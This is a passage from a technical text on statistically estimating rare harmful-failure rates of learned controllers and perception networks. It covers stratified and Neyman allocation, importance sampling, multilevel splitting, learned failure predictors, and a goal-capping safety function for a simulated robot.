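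The robot's collisions show how much each method can save. All of them occurred at goals of 38.47 inches or more, so divide the domain into two cells at that point. The far cell has 23.06 percent of the probability and a harm rate of 23.7 percent, and the near cell is assumed to have a harm rate of 0. With 100,000 runs, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Runs at far goals | Standard error (points) | Reduction in variance |
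|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | about 23,060 | 0.072 | none |
| Proportional allocation | 23,060 | 0.065 | 19% |
| Neyman allocation | 100,000 | 0.031 | 81% |

With Neyman allocation, about 18,600 runs would match the precision of 100,000 ordinary ones.

### The danger of skipping the safe cells

This saving depends on not testing the near goals. If the harm rate there were 0.1 percent, the estimate would be too low by 0.077 percentage points, more than twice its standard error. More runs at far goals would not reveal the mistake.

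For the 2019 network, the assumption is well supported, because about 77,000 runs at near goals produced no collision. But someone testing a retrained network has no such record. The boundary is also doubtful, because it is the lowest goal at which a collision was observed. The near cell is therefore free of collisions by construction, and the true boundary may be slightly lower. It is safer to choose the boundary from one set of runs and estimate the rates from another.

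An allocation that is ideal for one rate can also be poor for another. If slow obstacles cause task failures at every goal beyond 25 inches, as assumed earlier, a test confined to goals beyond 38.47 inches would miss more than half of those failures.

Testers usually estimate the cell rates from a pilot sample, for instance a few hundred runs in each cell. A cell with no failures in the pilot gets an estimated rate of 0 and therefore no further runs. A minimum allocation for each cell prevents this with little loss of precision. If the tester reserves 10 percent of the robot's runs for near goals, the variance is still 79 percent lower than under ordinary sampling. If those 10,000 runs cause no harm, the near cell can add at most about 0.02 percentage points to the overall harmful-failure rate, at 95 percent confidence.

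Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, propose a method that assigns the runs one at a time. After a small pilot, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible variance of each cell's outcomes. Before each new run, it draws one value $\sigma_d^2$ for every cell and calculates how much an extra run there would reduce the total variance:

$$\frac{W_d^2\sigma_d^2}{n_d(n_d+1)}.$$

The next run goes to the cell with the largest reduction. A cell with few runs has a wide range of possible variances, so it still gets some runs even if it has had no failures.

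On a benchmark with pass-or-fail outcomes, the method came within about 15 percent of the efficiency of an allocation based on the true variances. Simpler rules that treated the pilot estimates as exact could be more than ten times worse when the pilot was small. The gain over taking equal numbers of samples from every cell can be modest. It was only 7 to 14 percent in mean squared error on a collection of online comments grouped by a classifier's confidence. The proof that the method approaches Neyman allocation assumes that outcomes vary in every cell, so it does not apply if any cell is perfectly safe.

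*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) points out that adapting the allocation during the test has no benefit if the tester already knows the variances. If the tester doesn't know them, adapting is worthwhile only when the gain in precision outweighs the effort of learning them.

### Random testing and partition testing

Software engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether dividing up a program's inputs is worthwhile. In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. In random testing, the tester draws inputs without regard to classes. The argument was mainly about which method finds more failures, rather than which best estimates a rate.

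Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, simulated random and partition testing and found that random testing could often be more cost-effective. Many engineers had regarded it as the worst method available. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that partitions were most valuable when testers drew them narrowly around expected faults, and that passing a typical partition test is weak evidence that a program is reliable. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies*, showed that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing, depending on where the failures lie, but is never worse if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests.

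The same holds for proportional allocation in general. Random testing misses every failure with probability $(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the overall failure rate. If each class has probability $W_d$, failure rate $h_d$ and $N W_d$ tests, the probability of missing every failure is

$$\prod_d (1-h_d)^{N W_d} \le (1-p)^N,$$

because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. Proportional allocation is therefore at least as good as random testing both for finding failures and for estimating their rate.

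Other allocations can do much better or much worse. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, apply the argument to automated driving. Companies often prefer to test selected types of scenario instead of driving enormous distances, and the paper shows that neither approach always wins. To put numbers on this, suppose a tester makes 1,000 runs and can divide them equally among 100 types of scenario, but only one type contains failures:

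| Type with failures | Chance of missing them: 10 runs per type | Chance of missing them: 1,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of driving; half of its scenarios fail | 0.1% | 61% |
| 20% of driving; 1% of its scenarios fail | 90% | 14% |

Equal numbers work well for a rare type that often fails and badly for a common type that seldom does.

Finding more faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

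### Finding the variables that matter

The robot has only three scenario variables, which O'Brien and colleagues chose when they built the simulation. Real driving images differ in far more ways, and the tester may not know which ones affect a network. To address this in their 2021 study of a pedestrian detector, O'Brien and colleagues ranked the recorded variables by how much information each gives about the outcome, then tested how many to use.

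Their measure is mutual information. For an outcome $L$, such as harm or no harm, and a variable $C$ with a limited number of values, it is

$$I(L; C) = \sum_{\ell, c} p(\ell, c) \log \frac{p(\ell, c)}{p(\ell)\,p(c)}.$$

The mutual information between a variable and the outcome is 0 if the two are independent, and it rises as the variable predicts the outcome better. For the robot, the uncertainty about whether a run ends in a collision is 0.306 bits. Knowing only whether the goal is more than 38.47 inches away removes 0.124 bits, or about 40 percent, of that uncertainty.

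Two good variables may carry nearly the same information. Brightness and time of day, for example, both distinguish day from night. The method therefore picks variables one at a time and subtracts whatever a candidate shares with those already chosen:

$$\text{score}(C_j) = I(L; C_j) - \sum_{s \text{ chosen}} I(C_j; C_s).$$

This is quick to calculate, but it can overlook variables that matter only in combination. Suppose a parking car fails on wet, steep streets and on dry, flat ones, and that all four combinations of wet or dry and steep or flat are equally common. Neither wetness nor steepness alone then gives any information about failure, but together they determine the outcome.

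To decide how many variables to keep, O'Brien and colleagues split the test data at random into halves. They estimated each cell's failure rate from one half and used those rates to predict the overall rate in the other. They did this 50 times for each number of variables from one to six. Scenarios that differ in important ways share a cell when there are too few variables, and more cells are empty when there are too many. Three variables gave the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points.

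That small error is weak evidence that the cells can predict performance in new conditions. Random halves of the same data have nearly the same mix of conditions, so even the overall detection rate in one half would predict the rate in the other well. The test set contained 11,653 pedestrians. If detections were independent and the detector found between 47 and 87 percent of the pedestrians, chance alone would make the rates in the two halves differ by about 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points on average. A harder test would be to hold out all or most of one condition, such as the night images, and predict performance there.

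### The pedestrian detector

O'Brien and colleagues tested a standard object detector, Faster R-CNN, on 10,000 images from the Berkeley Deep Drive collection, recorded across the United States. Their three variables were the brightness of the image, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and whether the scene was a city street, a residential area or a highway. They divided brightness into ten bands, which gave 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 cells.

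They then predicted the detection rate in another 70,000 images from the same collection, divided into day and night and into small and large groups of pedestrians. The observed rates ranged from 47 to 87 percent, so the conditions made a large difference.

The predictions were less accurate for pedestrians in the road than for those off it, because the test contained only 484 people in the road, an average of 16 per cell, compared with 11,169 off it, an average of 372. More cells for pedestrians in the road were therefore empty, and assuming failure in those cells made the predicted detection rates too low. Underestimating detection is safer than overestimating it, but the imbalance is unfortunate because a car is most likely to hit pedestrians in the road. The error was much larger for large groups in the road at night than for any other category, but the observed rate for those groups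 came from a single image, so it is weak evidence of the method's accuracy.

Stratified sampling would address the imbalance by including more images of people in the road. The count of 484 may also overstate the evidence, because the study treats pedestrians in the same image as independent. If glare hides one person from the detector, it may well hide the others.

The predictions were off by around 10 points for two other image collections with different cameras and mountings. They were too high for Cityscapes, which was recorded in Germany in daylight and fair weather. For JAAD, which comes from North America and Europe, they were too low, though by only 5 points for pedestrians in the road.

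An optimistic error of 10 points matters a great deal for safety. If the predicted detection rate were 80 percent and the true rate 70 percent, the detector would miss 30 percent of pedestrians instead of the expected 20 percent. Assuming failure in empty cells does not protect against a tested cell performing worse in the new images. Smaller cells based on the same three variables would not help much either if the cause is a camera difference that none of the variables measures.

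### Cells that follow the failures

A regular grid divides every variable equally finely, even those that have no effect on the outcome. Chopin, Wang and Gerber (2025), in *Adaptive stratified Monte Carlo using decision trees*, instead fit the cells to a preliminary sample. Their algorithm halves the domain along the variable that most reduces the variation in outcomes within the halves, then splits each half in the same way until the cells reach a set size. Splitting along an irrelevant variable does not reduce this variation, so the algorithm tends to leave such variables undivided when there is enough data to identify them.

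The tester then draws a fresh sample from the finished cells, with the same number of runs in each. The whole procedure takes twice as many runs as an ordinary sample of that size, but using fresh runs keeps the estimate unbiased. The cells all have equal volume, so this is proportional allocation, and further cuts never increase the variance of the estimate. In numerical experiments, the method improved on ordinary sampling even with 50 variables, but the variables in that test had steadily decreasing influence, which favours this method.

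The proofs of faster convergence cover certain smooth functions that rise steadily with every variable, whereas a controller's outcome jumps between 0 and 1 and may do so several times. The algorithm can also fail to divide an important variable if the first cut brings no immediate gain. Suppose the parking car fails only on slopes between 2.5 and 7.5 percent, in a domain that runs from 0 to 10. Cutting the slope at 5 percent gives two halves with the same failure rate, so the algorithm may not make that cut, even though further cuts at 2.5 and 7.5 percent would separate the failures perfectly.

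O'Brien's dissertation also uses a decision tree, but the tree divides the internal values that an image classifier computes just before its final answer. The tester can then form cells even when nobody has recorded the weather or brightness, and can estimate the operating probabilities from unlabelled images from the new setting. O'Brien reports better predictions than with the recorded variables. However, the cells have no plain meaning, so a buyer cannot work out their operating probabilities from a weather record.

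### Adding robustness evidence to each cell

Many cells contain too little data for a useful estimate. For classifiers, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* fills the gap with evidence of robustness, meaning how often the network's answer stays correct when the input changes slightly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells smaller than the shortest distance between known examples of different classes, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
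2. Estimate the operating probability of each cell by fitting a smooth density to operating data.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count how many the network misclassifies.
4. Combine the cells' error rates in the usual weighted sum.

The main example is the unit square with 62,500 cells from the previous section. Known points of different classes were at least 0.004013 apart, so the researchers made the cells 0.004 wide.

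Unlike the 2019 method, this model allows for uncertainty in the operating probabilities. If $\hat o_d$ and $\hat h_d$ are independent estimates of a cell's operating probability and error rate, with expected values $o_d$ and $h_d$, the variance of their product is

$$h_d^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat o_d) + o_d^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat h_d) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat o_d)\operatorname{Var}(\hat h_d).$$

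The model adds these terms over all the cells, which assumes that the estimates for different cells are also independent. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to justify. In the main example, the density estimate smooths the data over a width of about 50 cells, so neighbouring cells have almost the same error. The published 97.5 percent upper limit on the overall error rate is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent, and is probably far too low. Applying the paper's formula to its listed variance gives a limit of about 0.9 percent.

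The labels of empty cells are another weak point. Where a cell contains no known example, the model takes the network's own most common answer as correct, on the assumption that the network does better than guessing in every cell. A network that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore appears to be right. The published results suggest that this may make the estimates optimistic:

| Example | Error rate on test data | Error rate estimated from cells |
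|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The model assumes that its data follow the operating distribution. If the test data also follow it, both columns estimate the same rate. The columns differ most for the sparse data, where more cells should be empty.

Images have far too many input dimensions for the full method. The researchers instead compressed each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimated the operating density in that smaller space, and checked robustness around a random sample of known images. This makes the calculation feasible, but the result covers only inputs close to images already collected. The researchers also ignored errors in the density and robustness estimates because they assumed that the choice of which images to check was the main source of uncertainty.

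The method would be easier to apply to a simulated robot in one respect, because the simulator detects collisions directly and nobody has to guess the correct label for an empty cell. The tester could estimate the harm rate around each scenario by rerunning it with small changes, but each run would simulate a whole task instead of a single classification.

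## Estimating harmful failures too rare for uniform sampling

Suppose a controller fails harmfully in one run in 100,000. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, or about 10 million uniformly sampled runs. Testers therefore use methods that steer runs toward dangerous scenarios. Some of these methods estimate how often failures occur, while others only find examples. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both produce a count of failures.

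### Searching for failures

Failures found by almost any search can help a developer repair a controller. But a buyer who wants to know how often the controller will hurt someone can't rely on the share of failures in a search, because the search picks scenarios that look dangerous. To estimate the real rate, the tester has to know how likely the search was to pick each scenario and correct for it.

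Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the testers added errors to the truck's reading of that vehicle's position. They chose the errors in three ways:

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
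| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Only the random runs can be used to estimate how often the truck collides under the assumed errors, because the other two methods yielded just examples of collisions. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so the rate is below about 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence.

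Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose the errors. The network receives more reward for likely errors than for unlikely ones, and a penalty if the run ends without a collision. The penalty grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, to produce whole sequences of errors. In each round, it keeps the 30 percent of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and retrains the model on them.

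Adaptive stress testing cost about 2 cents of computing per collision, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion method. But nearly all its collisions followed one pattern, and they depended on much less probable errors. Its error sequences had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method. The diffusion model's errors were about as likely as those in ordinary random runs, so its failures are better candidates for repair. Of its nine collisions, Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and attributed the other five to the planning software.

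### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives a rate even though the tester deliberately favours dangerous scenarios. The tester draws scenarios from a chosen density $q(x)$, called the proposal, and weights each harmful run by the operating density $o(x)$ divided by $q(x)$, as when predicting rates for new operating conditions. The estimate is

$$\hat p_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{o(x)}{q(x)}.$$

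Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_H) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\int \frac{o(x)^2}{q(x)}\,h(x)\,dx - p_H^2\right) = \frac{p_H\bar w - p_H^2}{N},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight of the harmful scenarios, averaged as they would occur in operation. When failures are rare, the term $p_H^2$ is usually negligible, and the relative standard error is about

$$\frac{SE}{p_H} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\bar w}{p_H N}}.$$

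If the tester samples from the operating distribution, every weight is 1. Sampling the harmful scenarios 500 times as densely reduces their weight to 1/500 and cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of 500.

For example, suppose the scenarios met in operation are uniformly distributed over the domain, and all the harmful ones lie in a box that fills 0.001 of it. If the overall harmful-failure rate is 0.00001, then 1 percent of the scenarios in the box are harmful. The tester draws half the runs from the box and half from the whole domain.

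Inside the box, the proposal density is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5, or 500.5 times the operating density, so each run there has a weight of about 0.002. Outside the box it is half the operating density, so each run has a weight of 2. The number of runs needed for a relative standard error of 10 percent is

$$N \approx \frac{\bar w}{p_H \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.002}{0.00001 \times 0.01} = 20{,}000.$$

About 10,000 of these runs fall in the box, and about 100 of them end in harm. Summing the weights of the harmful runs and dividing by 20,000 gives the true rate, 0.00001. Uniform sampling would have needed 500 times as many runs for the same precision. Stratified sampling, with the box as one cell and the rest of the domain as another, would work about equally well.

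### A second failure region outside the box

The saving depends on the box containing all the failures. Suppose that a second group of harmful scenarios lies elsewhere in the domain and also has a probability of 0.00001, so that the true harmful-failure rate is 0.00002. The uniform half of the test can reach these scenarios, but 20,000 runs will hit them only 0.1 times on average. The likely results are:

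| Hits in the second region | Chance | Estimated rate | Estimated relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.00001 | 10% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.00011 | 91% |

In nine tests out of ten, the tester gets an estimate of half the true rate, with a misleadingly small error estimate. In most of the other tests, a single run with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to more than five times the true rate. The method is unbiased because its estimates average 0.00002, the true rate, over many repeated tests, but almost no individual test gives an estimate near that value.

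The true standard error is about 0.00003, roughly 30 times what the tester typically calculates. The calculation uses only the weights of harmful runs that occurred, so it leaves out the large weight of a failure that the test missed. Reaching a relative standard error of 10 percent would now take about 5 million runs, as many as uniform sampling needs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of language models. A proposal that rarely samples some important failures can give a very unstable estimate even when it finds many others.

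Drawing every run from the box would be worse because it would never reveal the second group, however many runs were drawn, even though about 10,000 runs would be enough to measure the first group precisely.

The roughly 10,000 runs outside the box support a more cautious claim. If none ended in harm, the harmful-failure rate there is below about 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence. That limit is 30 times the estimated overall rate, and lowering it to 0.001 percent would take about 300,000 harmless runs outside the box. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of runs needed to measure a known failure region, but not the number needed to rule out an unknown one.

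### A bound that allows for unseen failures

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound on the probability that a controller violates its safety requirement when started from a set of states where it is supposed to be safe. The bound holds even if the proposal misses some failures. They first run simulations to learn where failures concentrate, choosing most starting points near the predicted edge of the failure region and some at random. They then draw a share $\alpha$ of the test runs from that region and the rest from the operating distribution, so no weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$.

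Let $\hat V$ be the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$p_H \le \hat p_H + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

The last term does not depend on the results, so it stays in the bound however small the observed variance is. In the example with the box, $W$ is 2 and $N$ is 20,000, so at 95 percent confidence the last term is 0.00086 and the whole bound is about 0.00087. The bound is about 87 times the estimated rate, but it remains valid even if there is a second failure region.

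Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on two simulated systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake behind another car. They derived the set of initial states by assuming hard braking, then simulated gentler braking, so some initial states led to a collision. The failure probability was 0.845 percent, and as they added runs, their bound approached this value faster than the standard binomial bound. In the second, a small four-rotor aircraft had to stay within a range of heights. A million runs gave a bound of 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent from the binomial method and a reference estimate of 1.37 percent.

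These failure rates are around 1 percent, which uniform sampling can measure well. The bound is much less useful for rarer failures, because its last term dominates. To show that a controller with a true failure rate of 0.00001 has a rate below 0.00002, a tester using this bound would need about 1.8 million runs, with half drawn from the box. With uniform sampling and the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, 600,000 runs would be enough if the expected six failures occurred.

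### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs a proposal that covers the failures. Multilevel splitting instead moves toward them gradually, through runs that come closer and closer to harm. It needs a score for how close each run came, such as the smallest distance between a parking car and anything around it. A tester might proceed as follows:

1. Run 20,000 scenarios drawn from the operating distribution and find the distance that a tenth of the runs came within, say 30 centimetres. This is the first level.
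2. Discard the other runs, and copy the remaining ones until there are 20,000 again.
3. Change each copied scenario slightly, for example by making the gap a little shorter, and run it again. If the car still comes within 30 centimetres, keep the new scenario; otherwise, go back to the old one. Repeat this several times. (If the operating distribution is not uniform, the tester must also reject some changes that lead to less likely scenarios.)
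4. Find the distance that a tenth of the new set came within, say 18 centimetres, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the next level would be contact.

The third step is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It spreads the copies over the scenarios below the current level in proportion to their operating probability. The harmful-failure rate is then the product of the shares that passed each level:

$$p_H = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(c(x) < L_k \mid c(x) < L_{k-1}),$$

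where $c(x)$ is the closeness score, $L_0$ is infinite, and $L_K$ is the threshold for harm. If a tenth of the runs pass each time, five levels reach a rate of 0.00001.

The survey by Corso and colleagues traces splitting to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who used it to estimate how particles pass through a material. Structural engineers later developed subset simulation, the version that keeps a fixed share of runs at each level. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) notes that the surviving runs already follow the right distribution for the next level, so the chains need no warm-up period.

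Splitting is efficient because it estimates several moderate probabilities instead of one tiny one. If a tenth of the runs passed at each of five levels, and the $N$ runs at each level were independent, the relative variance would be about $45/N$, so a relative standard error of 10 percent would take 4,500 runs per level. The actual number is higher because copies of the same scenario resemble each other. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical figure of 20,000 runs per level, or 100,000 in total, compared with 10 million for plain random sampling.

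### Splitting on a driver-assistance system

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used splitting to estimate a failure rate for OpenPilot, a commercially available driver-assistance system with learned vision networks. They simulated a highway with six vehicles for up to 10 seconds per run and varied the weather, the starting positions and the behaviour of the other drivers. They scored each run by its shortest time to collision and counted anything below 0.1 seconds as a failure, so the failures include some extremely close misses as well as crashes.

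OpenPilot failed in about one run in 10,000, or once per 1,250 miles at the simulated speeds. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, so a real car might avoid some of these crashes. The reference value came from about 160,000 random runs, which would contain only about 16 failures at that rate. Its relative standard error is therefore roughly 25 percent.

For failures this rare, splitting had as little as a tenth of the variance of random sampling with the same number of runs. Random sampling was more precise for events more common than about one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found and used it as the proposal for importance sampling. This reduced the variance to about a hundredth of random sampling's. However, the generative model could also miss any failure region that splitting had missed.

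The failures formed four groups, combining direct sunlight or rain with low or high relative speeds. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly output high uncertainty about the car ahead. The planning software did not account for that uncertainty and accelerated the vehicle into the car. A developer would not have found this fault by testing either component alone.

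### When closeness is a poor guide

Splitting works poorly when harm occurs without near misses. Suppose a car's vision network misses a pedestrian in one image but detects the same pedestrian in a slightly different one. The car hits the pedestrian in the first case and stops several metres short in the second. If splitting scores runs by distance to the pedestrian, it may discard the second run early, because the distance doesn't show how close that run was to failure. A score based on the network's confidence might work better, but testers would have to know to use it before the test. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) combines splitting with software that monitors formal driving rules, so testers can also handle failures other than collisions.

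Even a sensible score can steer all the runs toward one kind of failure. Suppose a parking car scrapes its neighbour in tight gaps and also slides into things on icy slopes. If tight gaps cause most of the near misses, the first levels may discard nearly every icy scenario, and small changes to the remaining scenarios will rarely turn a dry, level street into an icy hill. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe how the chains can get stuck in one region this way and give an inaccurate estimate. Their method keeps scenarios from several directions in the domain at every level. This helps when the directions separate the failure regions, but it cannot find a region that the initial sample never came near.

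Wang and colleagues replace the hand-designed score with one learned from labelled examples. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. On a handwritten-digit task, the average error of their estimates was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation. The method needs examples of known failures, so it could not be used on a controller that has none.

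They also prove a bound that holds no matter when the tester stops, but it limits how far the estimate can rise above the true rate. A safety decision needs a bound on the opposite error, an estimate that is too low.

### Learned failure predictors

Training produces many failures, mostly early on, while the controller is still poor. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Uesato and colleagues, uses these failures to train a second network that predicts how likely the finished controller is to fail in a given scenario. The predictor takes the scenario and the stage of training as inputs. It takes very little compute to run, so a tester can screen a very large number of scenarios and simulate only those it rates most likely to cause a failure.

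The best use of the predictor depends on the tester's aim. To find a failure quickly, the tester should run the scenario with the highest predicted probability. To estimate a rate, the tester should spread the runs more widely. Let $f(x)$ be the true probability of harm in scenario $x$, which may lie between 0 and 1 if some conditions vary from run to run. The proposal affects the variance only through the integral of $o(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$, which is smallest when

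$$q(x) \propto o(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

If two scenarios are equally common in operation, and one causes harm every time and the other 1 percent of the time, the tester should sample the first scenario ten times as often as the second. A search for failures would run only the first. If each scenario always produces the same outcome, the ideal proposal contains only harmful scenarios and the estimate has zero variance, but building that proposal requires already knowing where every failure is.

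Uesato and colleagues treat finding failures and estimating their probability as separate problems, and warn that plain random testing can miss failures entirely. A predictor that misses some failures poses a similar risk, because the estimated rate will usually be too low.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the predictor on networks that brake a car in front of an obstacle. One network drove on a uniform road and the other on a road with a patch of different friction. For each, they measured the average number of runs needed to find a failure, over 100 failures:

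| Method | Uniform road | Road with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Failure predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Distribution fitted to past failures | 3,991 | 4 |
| Predictor and fitted distribution | 3 | 5 |

The random runs imply a failure rate of about 0.009 percent on the uniform road. Treating the predictor's one failure in six runs as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of nearly 1,800. But random testing could easily have missed the problem, since a random test as long as the network's 5,000 training runs would have had about a 63 percent chance of finding no failure.

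The predictor's quality varied greatly with the training process. A network does not improve steadily as it trains, so its earlier failures may occur in different places from those that remain at the end. The fitted distribution was just as erratic. It was the fastest single method on the road with a patch but took thousands of runs on the uniform road.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits report only examples of failures and the effort needed to find them. But their fitted distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, whose density is easy to calculate. A tester could combine this mixture with the operating distribution, as in the box example, and weight the results to obtain a rate.

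A predictor can also improve the estimate without changing which scenarios the tester runs. Let $g(x)$ be the predicted probability of harm. The tester draws scenarios from the operating distribution and calculates

$$\hat p_H = E_o[g(x)] + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i) - g(x_i)\big).$$

The first term needs no simulation, because the predictor can score millions of scenarios with little compute. The second corrects the predictor's average error. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased for any predictor, whereas the quality of an importance-sampling estimate depends on how well the proposal covers the failures. This advantage can be small in practice when failures are very rare. At a rate of 0.00001, about 82 percent of tests with 20,000 runs contain no failures, and the estimate then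 depends almost entirely on the predictor.

### Diffusion-guided search

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, combine a learned score with a diffusion model. They train the model on randomly sampled inputs and the resulting behaviour of the system, then shift its output toward scenarios with a high score $S(x)$. If the original density is $p(x)$, the shifted density is

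$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta S(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_p\big[e^{\beta S(x)}\big].$$

A larger $\beta$ shifts the model further, which provably raises the chance of drawing a failure if failures tend to score higher than other scenarios.

The paper describes its method as a form of importance sampling, and weighting each sample by $Z e^{-\beta S(x)}$ would undo the shift in the sampling distribution. But the algorithm stops at the first failure and never uses these weights, so it finds examples of failures without estimating their rate. Even a corrected rate would apply to the distribution of scenarios that the diffusion model produces, which may differ from the operating distribution.

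Khandait and colleagues compared their diffusion method with FReaK, an established search tool, in ten attempts per requirement. In one test, five cars in a line had to keep a minimum distance from each other. Both methods found a violation in every attempt, but the diffusion method needed 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with about 110 for FReaK. The diffusion method's count excludes the 4,000 examples used to train its model, although the same model can be used for many requirements.

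The diffusion method did worse on a simulated automatic transmission. FReaK found violations of all ten requirements in every attempt, while the diffusion method never found a violation of three of them. Two of those three required the transmission to stay in a newly selected gear for at least 2.5 seconds. Because the gears change in discrete steps, many inputs get the same score, so the search can't use the score to choose between them. FReaK found violations of these requirements in fewer than nine simulations on average, but a tester who saw only the failed searches might have concluded that the transmission met them.

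## Adding a safety function and testing again

Every collision in the robot's first test happened with a goal of at least 38.47 inches. O'Brien and colleagues added a safety function rather than use this finding to retrain the network. A safety function is external logic that acts to prevent harm in conditions known to be hazardous.

O'Brien's dissertation compares a safety function to the pressure relief valve of a chemical plant. When the pressure gets too high, whatever the cause, the valve lets some of the material into another chamber until the pressure is safe again. Likewise, a safety function works even if no one understands the network's weights.

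### Capping the goal

The robot's safety function caps the goal passed to the network at 37.97 inches, half an inch below the lowest goal at which a collision occurred. Success still depends on the true goal. If the true goal is 48 inches, the network receives 37.97, but the robot has to get to 50 because it moves in steps of 5 inches.

The cap could have badly hurt the robot's performance. A robot that stopped at the first position past 37.97 inches would stop at 40 and miss all the goals beyond that, which make up 20 percent of the domain. The cap works because this network tends to drive the robot well past its goal once the obstacle has gone.

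O'Brien and colleagues ran the capped robot in 100,000 new scenarios from the same uniform distribution:

| Outcome | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% |
| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% |

On balance, nearly nine in ten of the former collisions became successes, because the lower goal number made the network hold the robot back until the obstacle had passed. Task failures rose by 0.63 percentage points, about seven standard errors, so the increase is real. It probably comes from scenarios with slow obstacles, where the robot used to collide and now waits until time runs out.

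The gain in success surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who do not expect it from safety functions in general. A second example in the dissertation shows the more usual trade-off. Its safety function withholds an image classifier's answer whenever the image belongs to a group in which the classifier got more than half of the test images wrong. O'Brien measured the effect with the F1 score, which rises with the share of correct answers that are kept and with the share of kept answers that are correct. Withholding answers raised the score in five of 15 combinations of network and image collection, mainly where the classifier was already poor, and lowered it in the other ten. The F1 score does not measure how much harm a wrong answer does, so a lower score may still be acceptable when a wrong answer means a missed melanoma.

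### Seven collisions

Seven collisions in 100,000 runs give an exact 95 percent interval of about 0.0028 to 0.0144 percent for the collision rate. O'Brien and colleagues report that harm fell by a factor of 700 (5,470 divided by 7 is 781), but the interval is consistent with a factor of roughly 380 to 1,950. The uncertainty in the original 5.47 percent rate adds almost nothing to this range.

The remaining collisions occurred where the goal and the obstacle's speed were both at their maximum. The speed makes sense, since an obstacle at 10 inches per second moves 10 inches between the network's decisions. The goal is harder to explain, because the network receives 37.97 for every goal well above the cap and the run continues after the robot reaches its goal. True goals of 42 and 50 inches should therefore produce the same movements, so it would be unwise to assume that 42 is safer.

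These are also the most violent collisions the simulation can produce. If the original collisions happened equally often at all speeds, the average energy of a collision has tripled, so harm weighted by energy has fallen by a factor of about 260 instead of 781.

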